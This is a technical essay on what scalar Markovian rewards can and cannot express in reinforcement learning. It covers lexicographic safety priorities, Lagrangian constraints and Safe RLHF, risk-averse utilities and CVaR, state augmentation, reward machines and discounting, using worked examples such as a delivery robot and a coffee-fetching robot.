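The reply is partly right for lexicographic priority. Suppose a delivery robot chooses once per run whether to wait, take an empty corridor, or cut through a crowded hall, where it hits someone with probability 0.1. The safety reward R₁ is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The speed reward R₂ is 0 for waiting, 1 for the corridor and 5 for the hall. If safety has priority, always taking the corridor is best, and any policy that ever enters the hall ranks below always waiting.

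If the robot receives the single reward wR₁ + R₂, waiting is worth 0, the corridor 1, and the hall 5 − 0.1w, so any weight above 40 makes the corridor the only optimum. In a known finite environment, a large enough weight always recovers the best lexicographic policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the smallest gap in J₁ between the safest policies and the rest is positive, and a large weight makes that gap outweigh any difference in J₂.

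However, no weight gives the full ranking. With w = 100, a robot that enters the hall in 10% of runs and takes the corridor in the rest scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is better than always waiting. With w = 1,000, a robot that enters the hall in 1% of runs also scores better than always waiting. Raising the weight narrows the range of misranked policies, but some always remain, because the weighted value changes gradually with the policy while the lexicographic ranking jumps as soon as the risk is above zero.

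It is debatable whether a designer should mind. Someone who takes the priority literally would prefer a robot that never delivers anything to one that enters the hall once in a million runs. Few people share that preference, and the weighted ranking is arguably closer to what everyone else wants.

A more practical problem is that the weight depends on the environment. In a building where the hall's collision risk is 0.01, a weight of 100 makes the hall worth 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 4, so the robot takes it. The designer would now need a weight above 400 to prevent this, and for any fixed weight, the robot will still take the hall if the risk is low enough. Skalse and Abate similarly note that approximating lexicographic priority with weights requires knowing something in advance about the highest value attainable under each reward.

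### Why a Lagrange multiplier is not enough

With a floor, even the best policy can be out of reach. The usual way to turn a floor into part of the objective is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of J₁. In the two-action environment the agent would maximise

J₂ + λ(J₁ − 0.5) = 1 − p + λ(p − 0.5).

If λ is below 1, the optimum is "always b", which breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, the optimum is "always a", which meets the constraint but earns nothing on R₂. At λ = 1 the expression equals 0.5 for every p, so the even mix is optimal, but so is "always b".

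Choosing the right multiplier isn't always enough to solve a constrained problem, and Szepesvári calls the belief that it is the "scalarization fallacy". Once the multiplier is fixed, the rewards merge into one ordinary reward, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the constrained problem, maximising the merged reward may produce a policy that doesn't solve it. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move at random with equal probability, Alice does equally well whatever she plays, but if she always plays rock, Bob can change his strategy and beat her.

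A deterministic policy may lose little in a large environment. Szepesvári cites a result that a problem with n constraints always has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most n states. So with one constraint, a deterministic policy may need to differ from that optimum in only one state. The loss depends on how much that state matters, and the two-action environment has only one state.

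To fix this, Szepesvári proposes changing the multiplier throughout training, raising it while the policy violates the constraint and lowering it while the policy has room to spare. In a simulation of a problem equivalent to our two-action example, the policy settled at the even mix when the multiplier adjusted faster than the policy, but kept swinging between the two extremes when the multiplier adjusted more slowly. He remarks that nearly all papers with a two-speed method for constrained problems make the policy adjust faster, though he had not seen a complete proof that making the multiplier faster works.

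Skalse and Abate suggest a similar approach for any rule given by a smooth function U(J₁, …, Jₖ), such as a smoothed version of the minimum. The algorithm estimates each Jᵢ and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases U. Each update is the same as one for a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights depend on the current policy. With a smoothed minimum, the reward with the lowest Jᵢ gets the largest weight. Skalse and Abate leave building and testing such an algorithm to future work.

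Neither method contradicts the theorem, because the agent no longer maximises one fixed reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly treats a wider class of problems, including constrained ones, as a game between the agent and a changing reward.

### Keeping the rewards separate

In a known environment, the designer can skip the merging. Each Jᵢ is linear in the occupancy measure, so a floor on Jᵢ adds one linear constraint, and a linear program finds the best policy that meets the floors.

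This works only if the agent may randomise, which can be hard to justify. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability. If the policy must be deterministic, even finding one that meets the constraints is NP-hard.

The proof uses the classic puzzle of whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits each of its N towns exactly once. Each town becomes a state, each road becomes an action, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy that completes such a round trip has a discounted return of 1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + …. A shorter loop through the home town gives a higher return, and a route that never comes back home gives only 1. A lower and an upper bound on the return can together require exactly the value for N towns, so finding a deterministic policy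 that meets both constraints solves the puzzle.

Miura's method from the previous section keeps the minimums but has no reward to maximise. In the two-action environment, only the even mix meets minimums of 0.5 for both J₁ and J₂. A minimum on a single reward can't single out the even mix, because either "always a" or "always b" scores at least as well. In general, minimums can separate a finite list of good policies from a finite list of bad ones exactly when no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of the good policies.

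Geometrically, each minimum makes a flat cut through the set of occupancy measures and discards one side. Deterministic policies correspond to corners of this set, so a single cut can remove any one of them and keep the others. Miura doesn't give an algorithm for finding suitable rewards and minimums.

### Which preferences are lexicographic?

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study priorities by starting from axioms about a person's preferences and deriving the form that the reward must take.

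In expected utility theory, a person compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if the person's preferences satisfy four axioms, the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number assigned to each outcome. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that without continuity the other three axioms still imply a utility, but it may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically, meaning that later numbers matter only when the earlier ones tie.

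Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom, "Safety First", under which one outcome is unsafe and any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. In the delivery example, with a collision as the unsafe outcome, the corridor is better than waiting and waiting is better than a collision. But no mixture of corridor and collision is exactly as good as waiting, so continuity fails. They prove that the utility then needs just two numbers, (0, u) for a safe outcome with ordinary utility u and (−1, 0) for the unsafe one. The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome.

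To extend this to sequences of events, they assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the discount factor. Its entries above the diagonal are zero, so future rewards of high priority can affect the totals of lower priority, but not the reverse. In the safety-first case, this multiplies each ordinary reward by the probability that the rest of the run stays safe.

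Shakerinava and colleagues also show that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, whereas the best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise and may depend on the starting distribution. They trace the difference to another axiom, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. Lexicographic priorities satisfy independence and break only continuity, but the floor of 0.5 in the two-action environment breaks independence. There, "always a" is better than "always b", but mixing each half-and-half with "always a" reverses the order, because the first remains "always a" and the second becomes the even mix, which is better.

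The theorem as stated doesn't cover the safety-first case. It assumes that the diagonal entries of Γ are below 1, so that every reward loses weight with delay, whereas the safety-first utility uses the undiscounted probability of disaster. Discounting the safety number would make the theorem apply, but later accidents would then count for less.

Shakerinava and colleagues are motivated by AI safety. They suggest that an AI system's first priority could be to stay within a sandbox or respect some other guardrail, with its task coming second. In their path-planning example, a penalty on time spent in a danger zone produces a path through the zone because that route is shorter. A constraint that allows some risk can do the same. Lexicographic priority produces a path that avoids the zone entirely, as does a constraint that allows no risk.

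They concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. Strict priority also leaves the second goal very little influence when almost every action changes the risk slightly. The robot's speed matters only when choosing between policies with exactly equal risk, and in a real building there may be hardly any such policies. Some algorithms therefore accept policies that are slightly worse than the best on the first goal, then use the second goal to choose among them.

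### Constraints and priorities in language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to maximise that reward. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and using a single reward means deciding in advance how much of one to give up for more of the other.

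Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF, a constrained training method, in 2024. According to *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025), it trains separate models of helpfulness and safety on two sets of comparisons, then maximises helpfulness under a safety constraint with a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard training algorithm. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) credits the method with reducing harmful outputs more than ordinary RLHF does, without much loss of helpfulness. Safe RLHF still trades helpfulness against safety, because the Lagrange multiplier sets their relative weight throughout training, although that weight now adjusts to the constraint. The same paper's claim that separate objectives avoid the trade-offs of a single reward is therefore too strong.

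The swinging in Szepesvári's simulation is a practical concern here because developers deploy the final model, so an algorithm whose policies are right only on average over the course of training is of limited use to them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) raises this problem and presents an algorithm with guarantees for the last policy that training produces. RLHF also usually penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and this penalty helps by breaking the exact ties that make a fixed multiplier fail.

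Another difficulty is that developers can only estimate whether a model meets the constraint. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains under a pessimistic version of the constraint, then tests whether the finished model meets the actual constraint with high confidence. In experiments on three small models of roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

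*SPA* (2025) uses lexicographic priority instead, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second. According to the paper, fully optimising harmlessness before working on helpfulness is infeasible for a language model. The method therefore approximates the priority by building pairs of better and worse answers that reflect it and fine-tuning the model on them. Training on these examples doesn't guarantee that the model will never trade a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness.

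Safe RLHF also typically limits only the expected safety cost, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "constraint" may suggest. As in Szepesvári's example with the two starting states, good results in some cases can offset violations in others. If a harmful answer has a cost of 1, a harmless one has a cost of 0 and the limit is 0.01, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in two hundred is within the limit. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* calls even infrequent dangerous outputs unacceptable, but a limit on the average cost doesn't rule them out unless that limit is zero.

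## Avoiding gambles

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer might still prefer the policy that reliably earns 5.

Expected utility theory describes this kind of caution with a concave function f, which gets flatter as the return G grows. The agent should then maximise the average of f(G) instead of the average of G. If f is the square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth half of √11, or 1.66.

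If a run consists of this single choice, a designer who dislikes the gamble can make an ordinary agent choose the safe option by setting the rewards to √5 for the safe option and √11 for winning the gamble. But most runs contain many rewards, and the square root applies to their total.

### The same choice with different earnings

Suppose an agent acts for two steps without discounting. In the first step, it earns 0 or 10 on a coin toss and arrives in the same state either way. It then chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The designer wants to maximise the expected square root of the total.

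| Earned so far | Take the certain 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2.00 | ½√10 + ½√0 = 1.58 |
| 10 | √14 = 3.74 | ½√20 + ½√10 = 3.82 |

The agent should take the certain 4 if it has earned nothing and gamble if it has earned 10. It should switch at earnings of 2.25, where both options are worth 2.5. A Markovian reward function cannot express both preferences, because the second step has the same rewards in both cases and the first step only adds a constant to the total.

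Skalse and Abate explain that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. This explanation fits here because f applies to the total of each run, although it didn't fit their rules on combining several rewards.

The loss in this example is small. An agent that always takes the certain 4 gets an average of 2.87, compared with 2.91 for the best policy. These averages are equivalent to guaranteed totals of 8.24 and 8.46.

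The problem also affects policies without memory. Suppose the agent chooses the first amount itself. There are then four deterministic policies, with the values shown in the table. Under a Markovian reward, a policy's value is the sum of a separate term for each step, as in the XOR task. The certain 4 must therefore have a higher value than the gamble after both first choices or after neither, so no Markovian reward reproduces the table's ranking. A Markovian reward can still make the best policy, taking the 10 and then gambling, the only optimal one.

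The general reason is that occupancy measures are averages, so they don't record how the rewards are spread across runs. An example is the environment with one state and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 for a and 0 for b. One policy chooses a or b with equal probability at the start and repeats that action forever, so its return is 10 or 0. Another makes a new random choice at every step, with the same probabilities. Both policies have the same occupancy measure, so they have the same expected return under every Markovian reward. But the variance of the return is 25 for the first policy and about 1.3 for the second, and a designer with a square-root utility prefers the second.

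### Only straight-line changes to the return are possible

A designer might still hope for a less obvious reward R₂ whose return G₂ equals f(G₁), where G₁ is the original return. A theorem by Skalse and Abate rules this out. If γ is at least 0.5 and G₁ and G₂ rank all trajectories in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive constant b. An increasing f never changes the order of trajectories, so the theorem applies to it. The only functions left are straight lines, which involve no caution at all.

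The proof relies on the fact that when γ is at least 0.5, a trajectory can divide its total discounted weight between two transitions in any proportion. With γ = 0.5, the steps have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so choosing which steps go to the first transition is like choosing the binary digits of a number.

Now take three transitions x, y and z with original rewards of 0, 1 and 4. Repeating y forever gives the same return as a trajectory that puts a quarter of the weight on z and the rest on x. If R₂ ranks all trajectories as R₁ does, these two must also tie under R₂, so R₂(y) must lie a quarter of the way from R₂(x) to R₂(z). Taking the square root of each reward would give 0, 1 and 2, which puts y halfway. The same argument works for any three transitions, so R₂ can only be a stretched and shifted copy of R₁. (The published proof makes the argument geometrically.)

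As corollaries, no Markovian reward can turn a return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities, unless the original reward is trivial:

- exponential utility, 1 − exp(−αG), where a larger α means more caution
- isoelastic utility, which includes the square root and the logarithm
- quadratic utility, G − αG², for returns up to 1/(2α), where it stops rising.

(The paper prints the exponential utility as 1 − exp(αG), which falls as the return rises. The corollary covers every non-zero α, so the slip does no harm.)

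Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three transitions rank all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, even though neither set is a rescaled version of the other. The rankings match because the first difference between two trajectories outweighs everything after it. This matters little in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

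### Trajectories that cannot happen

The theorem requires the two returns to agree on every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the environment. For example, the designer of a household robot has no reason to care about a trajectory in which the robot moves from the kitchen to the garage in a single step.

If only possible trajectories count, the theorem can fail. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where a single path leads to each state and rewards stop at the ends of the branches. The state then reveals everything the agent has earned, so the designer can apply any f. If the agent has a discounted return of g after t steps and is about to earn r, the new reward is

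[f(g + γᵗr) − f(g)] / γᵗ.

Discounting cancels the division by γᵗ, so these rewards add up to f(G) − f(0).

Skalse and Abate nevertheless defend their stricter condition, again on the grounds that a designer shouldn't need to know the environment in advance.

This defence is reasonable, but the negative result doesn't depend on it. Every trajectory in the two-step example is possible, and so is every sequence of actions in an environment with one state. For a particular environment, a designer can check whether the agent can reach the same state with different amounts of accumulated reward. This is usually possible in a task that gives reward along the way, but not in a board game that gives reward only at the end, with no discounting. In such a game, the designer can express any attitude to risk by choosing the rewards for a win, a draw and a loss.

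### The exception for exponential utility

The corollary on exponential utility depends on the constant discount. Suppose the original return is undiscounted and no reward is negative. Split the return into the first reward r and the rest, G′. Then

1 − exp(−α(r + G′)) = [1 − exp(−αr)] + exp(−αr) · [1 − exp(−αG′)].

The first bracket depends only on the latest reward, and the last bracket is the same utility applied to the rest of the run. The factor between them acts as a discount, so a Markovian reward of 1 − exp(−αr) with a transition-dependent discount of exp(−αr) reproduces the exponential utility exactly. Since r is never negative, the discount never exceeds 1.

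In the two-step example with α = 0.1, the agent chooses the certain 4 over the gamble whether it has earned nothing or 10 in the first step. If it has earned nothing, it values the certain 4 at 0.330 and the gamble at 0.316. If it has earned 10, it gets a reward of 0.632 for that, and later rewards are multiplied by 0.368. It then values the certain 4 at 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.330 = 0.753 and the gamble at 0.748.

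An exponential utility works because past earnings multiply the utilities of both options by the same factor, apart from a shared constant, so they never change the agent's choice. A designer who wants the agent to take more risks once it has earned more therefore can't use one. A transition-dependent discount doesn't make a square-root utility expressible with a Markovian reward either, because it would also scale both options equally.

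### What working backwards can optimise

Dynamic programming finds an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step. In each state it picks the best action given the results for the states that may come next. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which features of the distribution of returns this method can optimise when runs have a fixed length and no discounting.

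They show that any such feature must pass two tests. First, adding the same amount to two gambles must not reverse the preference between them, because the method chooses an action without knowing what the agent has already earned. The second test is essentially the independence axiom from the previous section. The square root fails the first test, because adding 10 to both options in the two-step example reversed the preference.

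The mean, the exponential utilities and rescaled versions of them are the only features that change gradually with the distribution and pass both tests. Marthe and colleagues show that this remains true even if the algorithm tracks the whole distribution of future returns, as in distributional reinforcement learning. When such algorithms optimise other features, they can't guarantee an optimal policy, though in some experiments they have learned faster or reached a higher expected return.

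This result is consistent with the corollary of Skalse and Abate, which excludes exponential utility but assumes a constant discount below 1. The result of Marthe and colleagues for exponential utility also does not hold with discounting. The utility of the whole run is then 1 − exp(−α(r + γG′)), so the coefficient on the rest of the run is αγ instead of α. With γ = 0.9, the coefficient falls to about a tenth of α after 22 steps, and the agent becomes less cautious over time. Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel showed in 1987 that dynamic programming can handle this by using a different utility at each step, but the best action may then depend on the time as well as the state.

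### Variance and the worst cases

Instead of using expected utility, a designer might express caution by taking the mean return and subtracting a penalty for the return's variance. Variance depends on the whole distribution of returns and can't be calculated by scoring each run separately and averaging the scores. For example, a certain return of 0 and a certain return of 10 both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 25. If variance were an average of scores, the coin toss would have zero variance too, because its score would be the average of the scores for 0 and 10.

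Penalizing variance also penalizes returns above the mean. If the objective is the mean minus the variance, a guaranteed return of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 1 or 5 scores 3 − 4 = −1. The agent therefore chooses the guaranteed return, even though the gamble never returns less.

Another common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction τ of runs. With τ = 0.5, the opening gamble scores 0, because the worst half of its runs earns nothing, and the certain 5 scores 5. The gamble scores higher only if τ is above about 0.92. At τ = 1, CVaR is the expected return.

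The plan with the highest CVaR before a run starts can differ from the plan with the highest CVaR when the agent has to choose. The following example is adapted from Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Each run starts with a coin toss. Heads gives a reward of 3 and ends the run. Tails lets the agent choose between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. Let τ = 0.5.

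Before the toss, planning to take the certain 1 scores 1, because the worst half of runs all earn 1. Planning to gamble scores 1.5, because a quarter of all runs earn 0 and the rest of the worst half earn 3. But after tails, the certain 1 scores 1 and the gamble scores 0. An agent that plans backwards from the last step would therefore choose the certain 1, even though planning to gamble scores higher before the toss.

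These quantities are easier to measure for a fixed policy than to optimise. Marthe and colleagues note that dynamic programming can compute the variance by tracking the average return and the average squared return together. No known short list of numbers does the same for CVaR. An algorithm can approximate CVaR by storing a summary of the whole distribution at each step, and Marthe and colleagues prove that the error grows at most with the square of the run's length.

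### Carrying the return so far in the state

A designer can avoid the square-root problem by adding the agent's earnings to the state, which is an example of state augmentation. The agent in the two-step example then arrives in one of two states, "earned 0" or "earned 10". Each reward is the increase in the square root of total earnings. In the first state, the certain 4 is worth 2.00 and the gamble is worth 1.58 on average. In the second, they are worth 0.58 and 0.65. An ordinary agent now makes the right choice in both states.

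This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the reward is no longer Markovian in the original states. It does make learning harder, because earnings can take any value and the algorithm has to learn what to do across a continuous range of them. Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this approach in 2011 to optimise CVaR. Ávila Pires and colleagues call the extra number "stock" and update it after each reward r by

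new stock = (old stock + r) / γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now is worth as much as a reward of 1 at the next step.

They prove that an ordinary reward on the augmented state can express an expected utility if multiplying all returns by γ never changes the ranking of gambles under f. For runs of unlimited length, they also require a limit on how steep f can be. The square root meets the first condition but is infinitely steep at zero, so their proof covers it only for runs of limited length. Exponential utility fails the first condition when γ is below 1. They suggest that storing the elapsed discount γᵗ as a separate number, as some earlier work did, may remove this restriction.

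No reward on the augmented state can directly express an objective that isn't an expected utility, and that includes CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott's method gets round this by choosing a threshold b before the run starts. The best achievable CVaR is the largest value, over all thresholds and policies, of

b − (1/τ) · (the average amount by which the return falls short of b).

For a fixed b, minimising the average shortfall is an expected-utility problem, which the agent can solve if it starts with a stock of −b. The designer then searches for the best b.

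In the coin-toss example, the best threshold is 3. Planning to gamble gives an average shortfall of ¼ × 3 = 0.75 and a score of 3 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. After tails, the threshold is still 3. The certain 1 falls short of it by 2 and the gamble by 1.5 on average, so the agent still gambles, as planned. But the right threshold depends on the environment, so a designer can't write it into the reward without knowing what the agent can achieve. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that trying a grid of closely spaced thresholds gives nearly the best result, though the width the grid needs varies from case to case.

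### Experiments with stock

To test these ideas, Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN on top of DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. Its neural network receives the stock along with the state and predicts a distribution of returns for each action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

One test of CVaR used a four-by-four grid with a safe reward in one corner and a larger reward in another, surrounded by cells with random penalties. The agents from 30 separate training runs broadly matched the theory, going to the safe corner when τ was small and more often to the risky corner as τ increased. Each agent adapted to different values of τ without retraining, because only its starting stock changed.

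In some runs, however, the agent earned nothing, which is a bad result for any τ. Errors in the predicted returns sometimes made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, dividing its negative stock by γ at every step made the stock more negative, until no future reward could make up the shortfall.

In other tests, the agent had to achieve an exact return and was penalised for the distance between its return and that target. In one grid without randomness, the agent's average return was within 0.15 of the target for each of eight targets between −8 and 7. Abel and Ho mention using stock similarly, to keep a return within a range.

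The hardest test used the Atari game Pong, in which a player gains a point for scoring and loses one when the opponent scores. The agent had to reach chosen discounted scores, which sometimes meant letting the opponent score. For targets from −4 to 2, its average discounted score was within about 0.25 of the target, but for a target of 4 it averaged only 2.26. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of such high scores.

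They also had to shorten the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With their discount of 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point won after 25 seconds counts for only about 0.32 in the return, and later points count for even less. They could reproduce the Pong results only when the algorithm also replaced the stocks in recorded play with randomly chosen ones during training. This is valid because the ball and paddles move in the same way whatever the stock is, and it lets the agent learn from situations it rarely meets.

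## Doing things in order, and doing things forever

A discounted Markovian reward can fail on two kinds of goal, for different reasons. In the first, a robot has to fetch coffee and then bring it to an office. Whether it should earn anything for entering the office depends on where it has been, but a Markovian reward depends only on its latest move. Adding memory fixes this. In the second, a rover has to reach its base, no matter how long that takes. This goal needs no record of the past, but discounting makes a late arrival worth less than an early one, and adding memory doesn't change that.

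### Coffee first, then the office

In a corridor of three cells, for example, there might be a coffee machine at the left end, a hall in the middle and an office at the right end. The robot starts in the hall, and the run ends when it enters the office. To do the task, it has to go left on its first visit to the hall and right on its second, although its location is the same both times.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for entering the office and a bonus c for entering the coffee cell, with γ = 0.9. The robot has three obvious plans:

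- Going straight to the office is worth 1.
- Fetching coffee once and delivering it is worth c + 0.81.
- Moving back and forth between the hall and the coffee machine forever is worth c + 0.81c + 0.81²c + … = c/0.19.

The robot does best by skipping the coffee if c is below 0.19, and by never delivering any if c is above 0.19. At exactly 0.19, all three plans are worth 1.

No other reward on locations and moves does better, whatever the discount. If fetching and delivering is optimal, both moves are optimal in the hall, so going straight to the office is also optimal. Choosing at random helps only a little. A robot that goes left with probability 0.9 whenever it is in the hall arrives with coffee in 90% of runs but makes nine trips to the machine on average.

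*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task in an office gridworld of 12 by 9 cells. A robot earns 1 if it steps left to the coffee machine, steps back and then walks two cells down to the office. If it walks straight down instead, it earns 0, even though its last move is the same.

### Building a reward machine

A reward machine adds the memory that a Markovian reward function lacks. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton that takes events as input, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". A separate labelling function maps each transition in the environment to the events that occur on it. The machine uses these events to move to its next state, and its current state determines which reward function applies.

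Their version of the coffee task also includes decorations that the robot must not step on. It needs two working states and an end state:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
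| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

Entering the office can earn either 0 or 1, so the reward is not Markovian on locations. It is Markovian on pairs of a location s and a machine state u, because the latest transition and the current machine state together determine both the reward and the next machine state u′. The pairs therefore form an ordinary environment, called the product, in which an action leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with the same probability as it leads from s to s′ in the original. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached.

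In the corridor, the hall becomes two states. From "hall, no coffee", going left is worth 0.81, because the reward of 1 comes two steps later, and going right ends the run with no reward. From "hall, has coffee", going right is worth 1 and going left at most 0.81. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can now learn to go left in the first state and right in the second.

The same method works for the earlier task of always moving in one direction. A machine with five states, one for the start and one for each direction, can record the robot's first move and penalise every later move that differs from it.

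Reward machines still have limits because they are finite. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a machine can only distinguish between histories that match different regular expressions from a finite list. Regular expressions describe the patterns a finite automaton can recognise. A machine with eleven states can count from zero to ten visits, but no machine can give a reward equal to the number of visits so far if that number has no upper limit. For the same reason, a machine can't generally store the stock from the previous section.

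### Can a designer always put the history in the state?

Any reward that depends on the past becomes Markovian if the state contains the whole past, and reward machines are a practical way to extend the state. A common objection to the negative results in this field is therefore that they only reflect the wrong choice of state. This objection leaves out the drawbacks of a larger state.

Storing the full history in the state is impractical. A robot with four possible moves has more than a trillion (4²⁰) possible sequences of moves after 20 steps. It also never returns to the same state within a run, so a learning algorithm that treats each state separately can't apply what it learned at one step to any later step in that run.

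A reward machine is smaller because it keeps only what the task needs. A machine with two working states turns the gridworld's 108 cells into 216 pairs. But some tasks need much larger machines. Visiting n places in a fixed order takes n working states, while collecting n items in any order takes about 2ⁿ, because the machine has to track which items the robot already has. Ten items would give about 1,024 × 108 = 110,592 pairs.

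More pairs usually mean more training, but an agent that knows the machine can avoid much of the extra training. When the robot walks from the hall to the office without coffee, it can work out that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee. It can therefore learn about every machine state from each real step, just as the Pong agent in the previous section learned from replaced stocks.

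*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) measures the effect in office gridworlds. The simplest task is to deliver coffee, and the most complex is to visit A, B, C and D, then collect mail and coffee in either order, then go to the office. Q-learning needed between about 480,000 and 1.8 million steps on average, depending on the setting, with a spread about as large as the averages. R-MaxRM, an algorithm that uses the structure of the machine, needed between 27,000 and 98,000. Part of this gap probably arises because R-MaxRM also builds a model of the environment and Q-learning doesn't.

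The designer also has to know which events matter, and the agent has to detect them. Suppose a sensor falsely reports coffee on 1% of steps. After 100 steps, there is a 63% chance that it has done so at least once. A false report moves the machine to "has coffee", where it stays until the run ends, so the robot goes to the office without coffee. The same error would do little harm if the reward depended only on the current step.

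Parac and colleagues address this problem with a method called Prob-IRM, which also learns the machine from experience. It assigns a probability to each event instead of trusting the sensor, then searches for a short set of logical rules that fits the histories that are most certain. While the agent acts, Prob-IRM tracks how likely the machine is to be in each state. In their tests with noisy sensors, it performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to summarize the past.

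Memory also doesn't fix every problem described in the earlier sections. An even mix of rock, paper and scissors still can't be the only optimal policy, however much history the state contains.

### When the discount changes the goal

Suppose the rover can take a fast route, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or a sure route, which takes 11 steps longer. If the designer wants only that the rover eventually reaches its base, the sure route is better.

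The obvious reward is 1 for arriving. If the fast route takes n steps and γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth

fast: 0.99ⁿ × 0.9
sure: 0.99ⁿ × 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.99ⁿ × 0.895.

The rover takes the fast route and never arrives in one run out of ten. Extra memory wouldn't help, because the designer already knows everything relevant about the rover's past and the problem is the size of the penalty for a delay.

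Raising γ above about 0.9905 solves the problem in this environment by making the sure route better. But with γ = 0.999, the rover again chooses the fast route if the sure one is at least 106 steps longer, and with γ = 0.9999, if it is at least 1,054 steps longer. For every γ below 1, there is some delay d at which γᵈ falls below 0.9, so no single γ works with this reward in every environment.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even reward machines can't always solve this problem when the designer knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. For some sets of states and actions, whichever reward machine and discount factor γ the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities under which maximising the discounted reward doesn't maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

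Their proof gives the agent a choice between a quick action and a waiting state. Suppose the quick action always reaches the goal and the agent can never leave the waiting state. The reward must then favour the quick action by some margin. Now make the quick action fail occasionally, and give the agent a tiny chance at each step of moving from the waiting state to the goal. Waiting now succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better choice. But the agent usually waits so long that, after discounting, what happens afterwards counts for almost nothing. If the changes are small enough, the quick action still scores higher.

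For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving. If the quick action works 90% of the time and the agent leaves the waiting state with probability 0.001 at each step, the quick action is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth only about 0.09.

The proof doesn't rely on the machine being finite, so it also covers bounded rewards that depend on the whole history. With unbounded rewards, a designer could cancel the discount by giving a reward of 1/γᵗ for arriving at step t. No finite reward machine can do this, because it requires a clock in the state and rewards that grow without limit.

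A designer can still choose a suitable γ for a known environment. Alur and colleagues describe earlier methods that work for any sufficiently large γ, but the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. In practice, people pick a large value and hope it is enough. A designer who already knows that the sure route is best doesn't need a large γ, because Skalse and Abate's construction from the first section can penalise every departure from that route.

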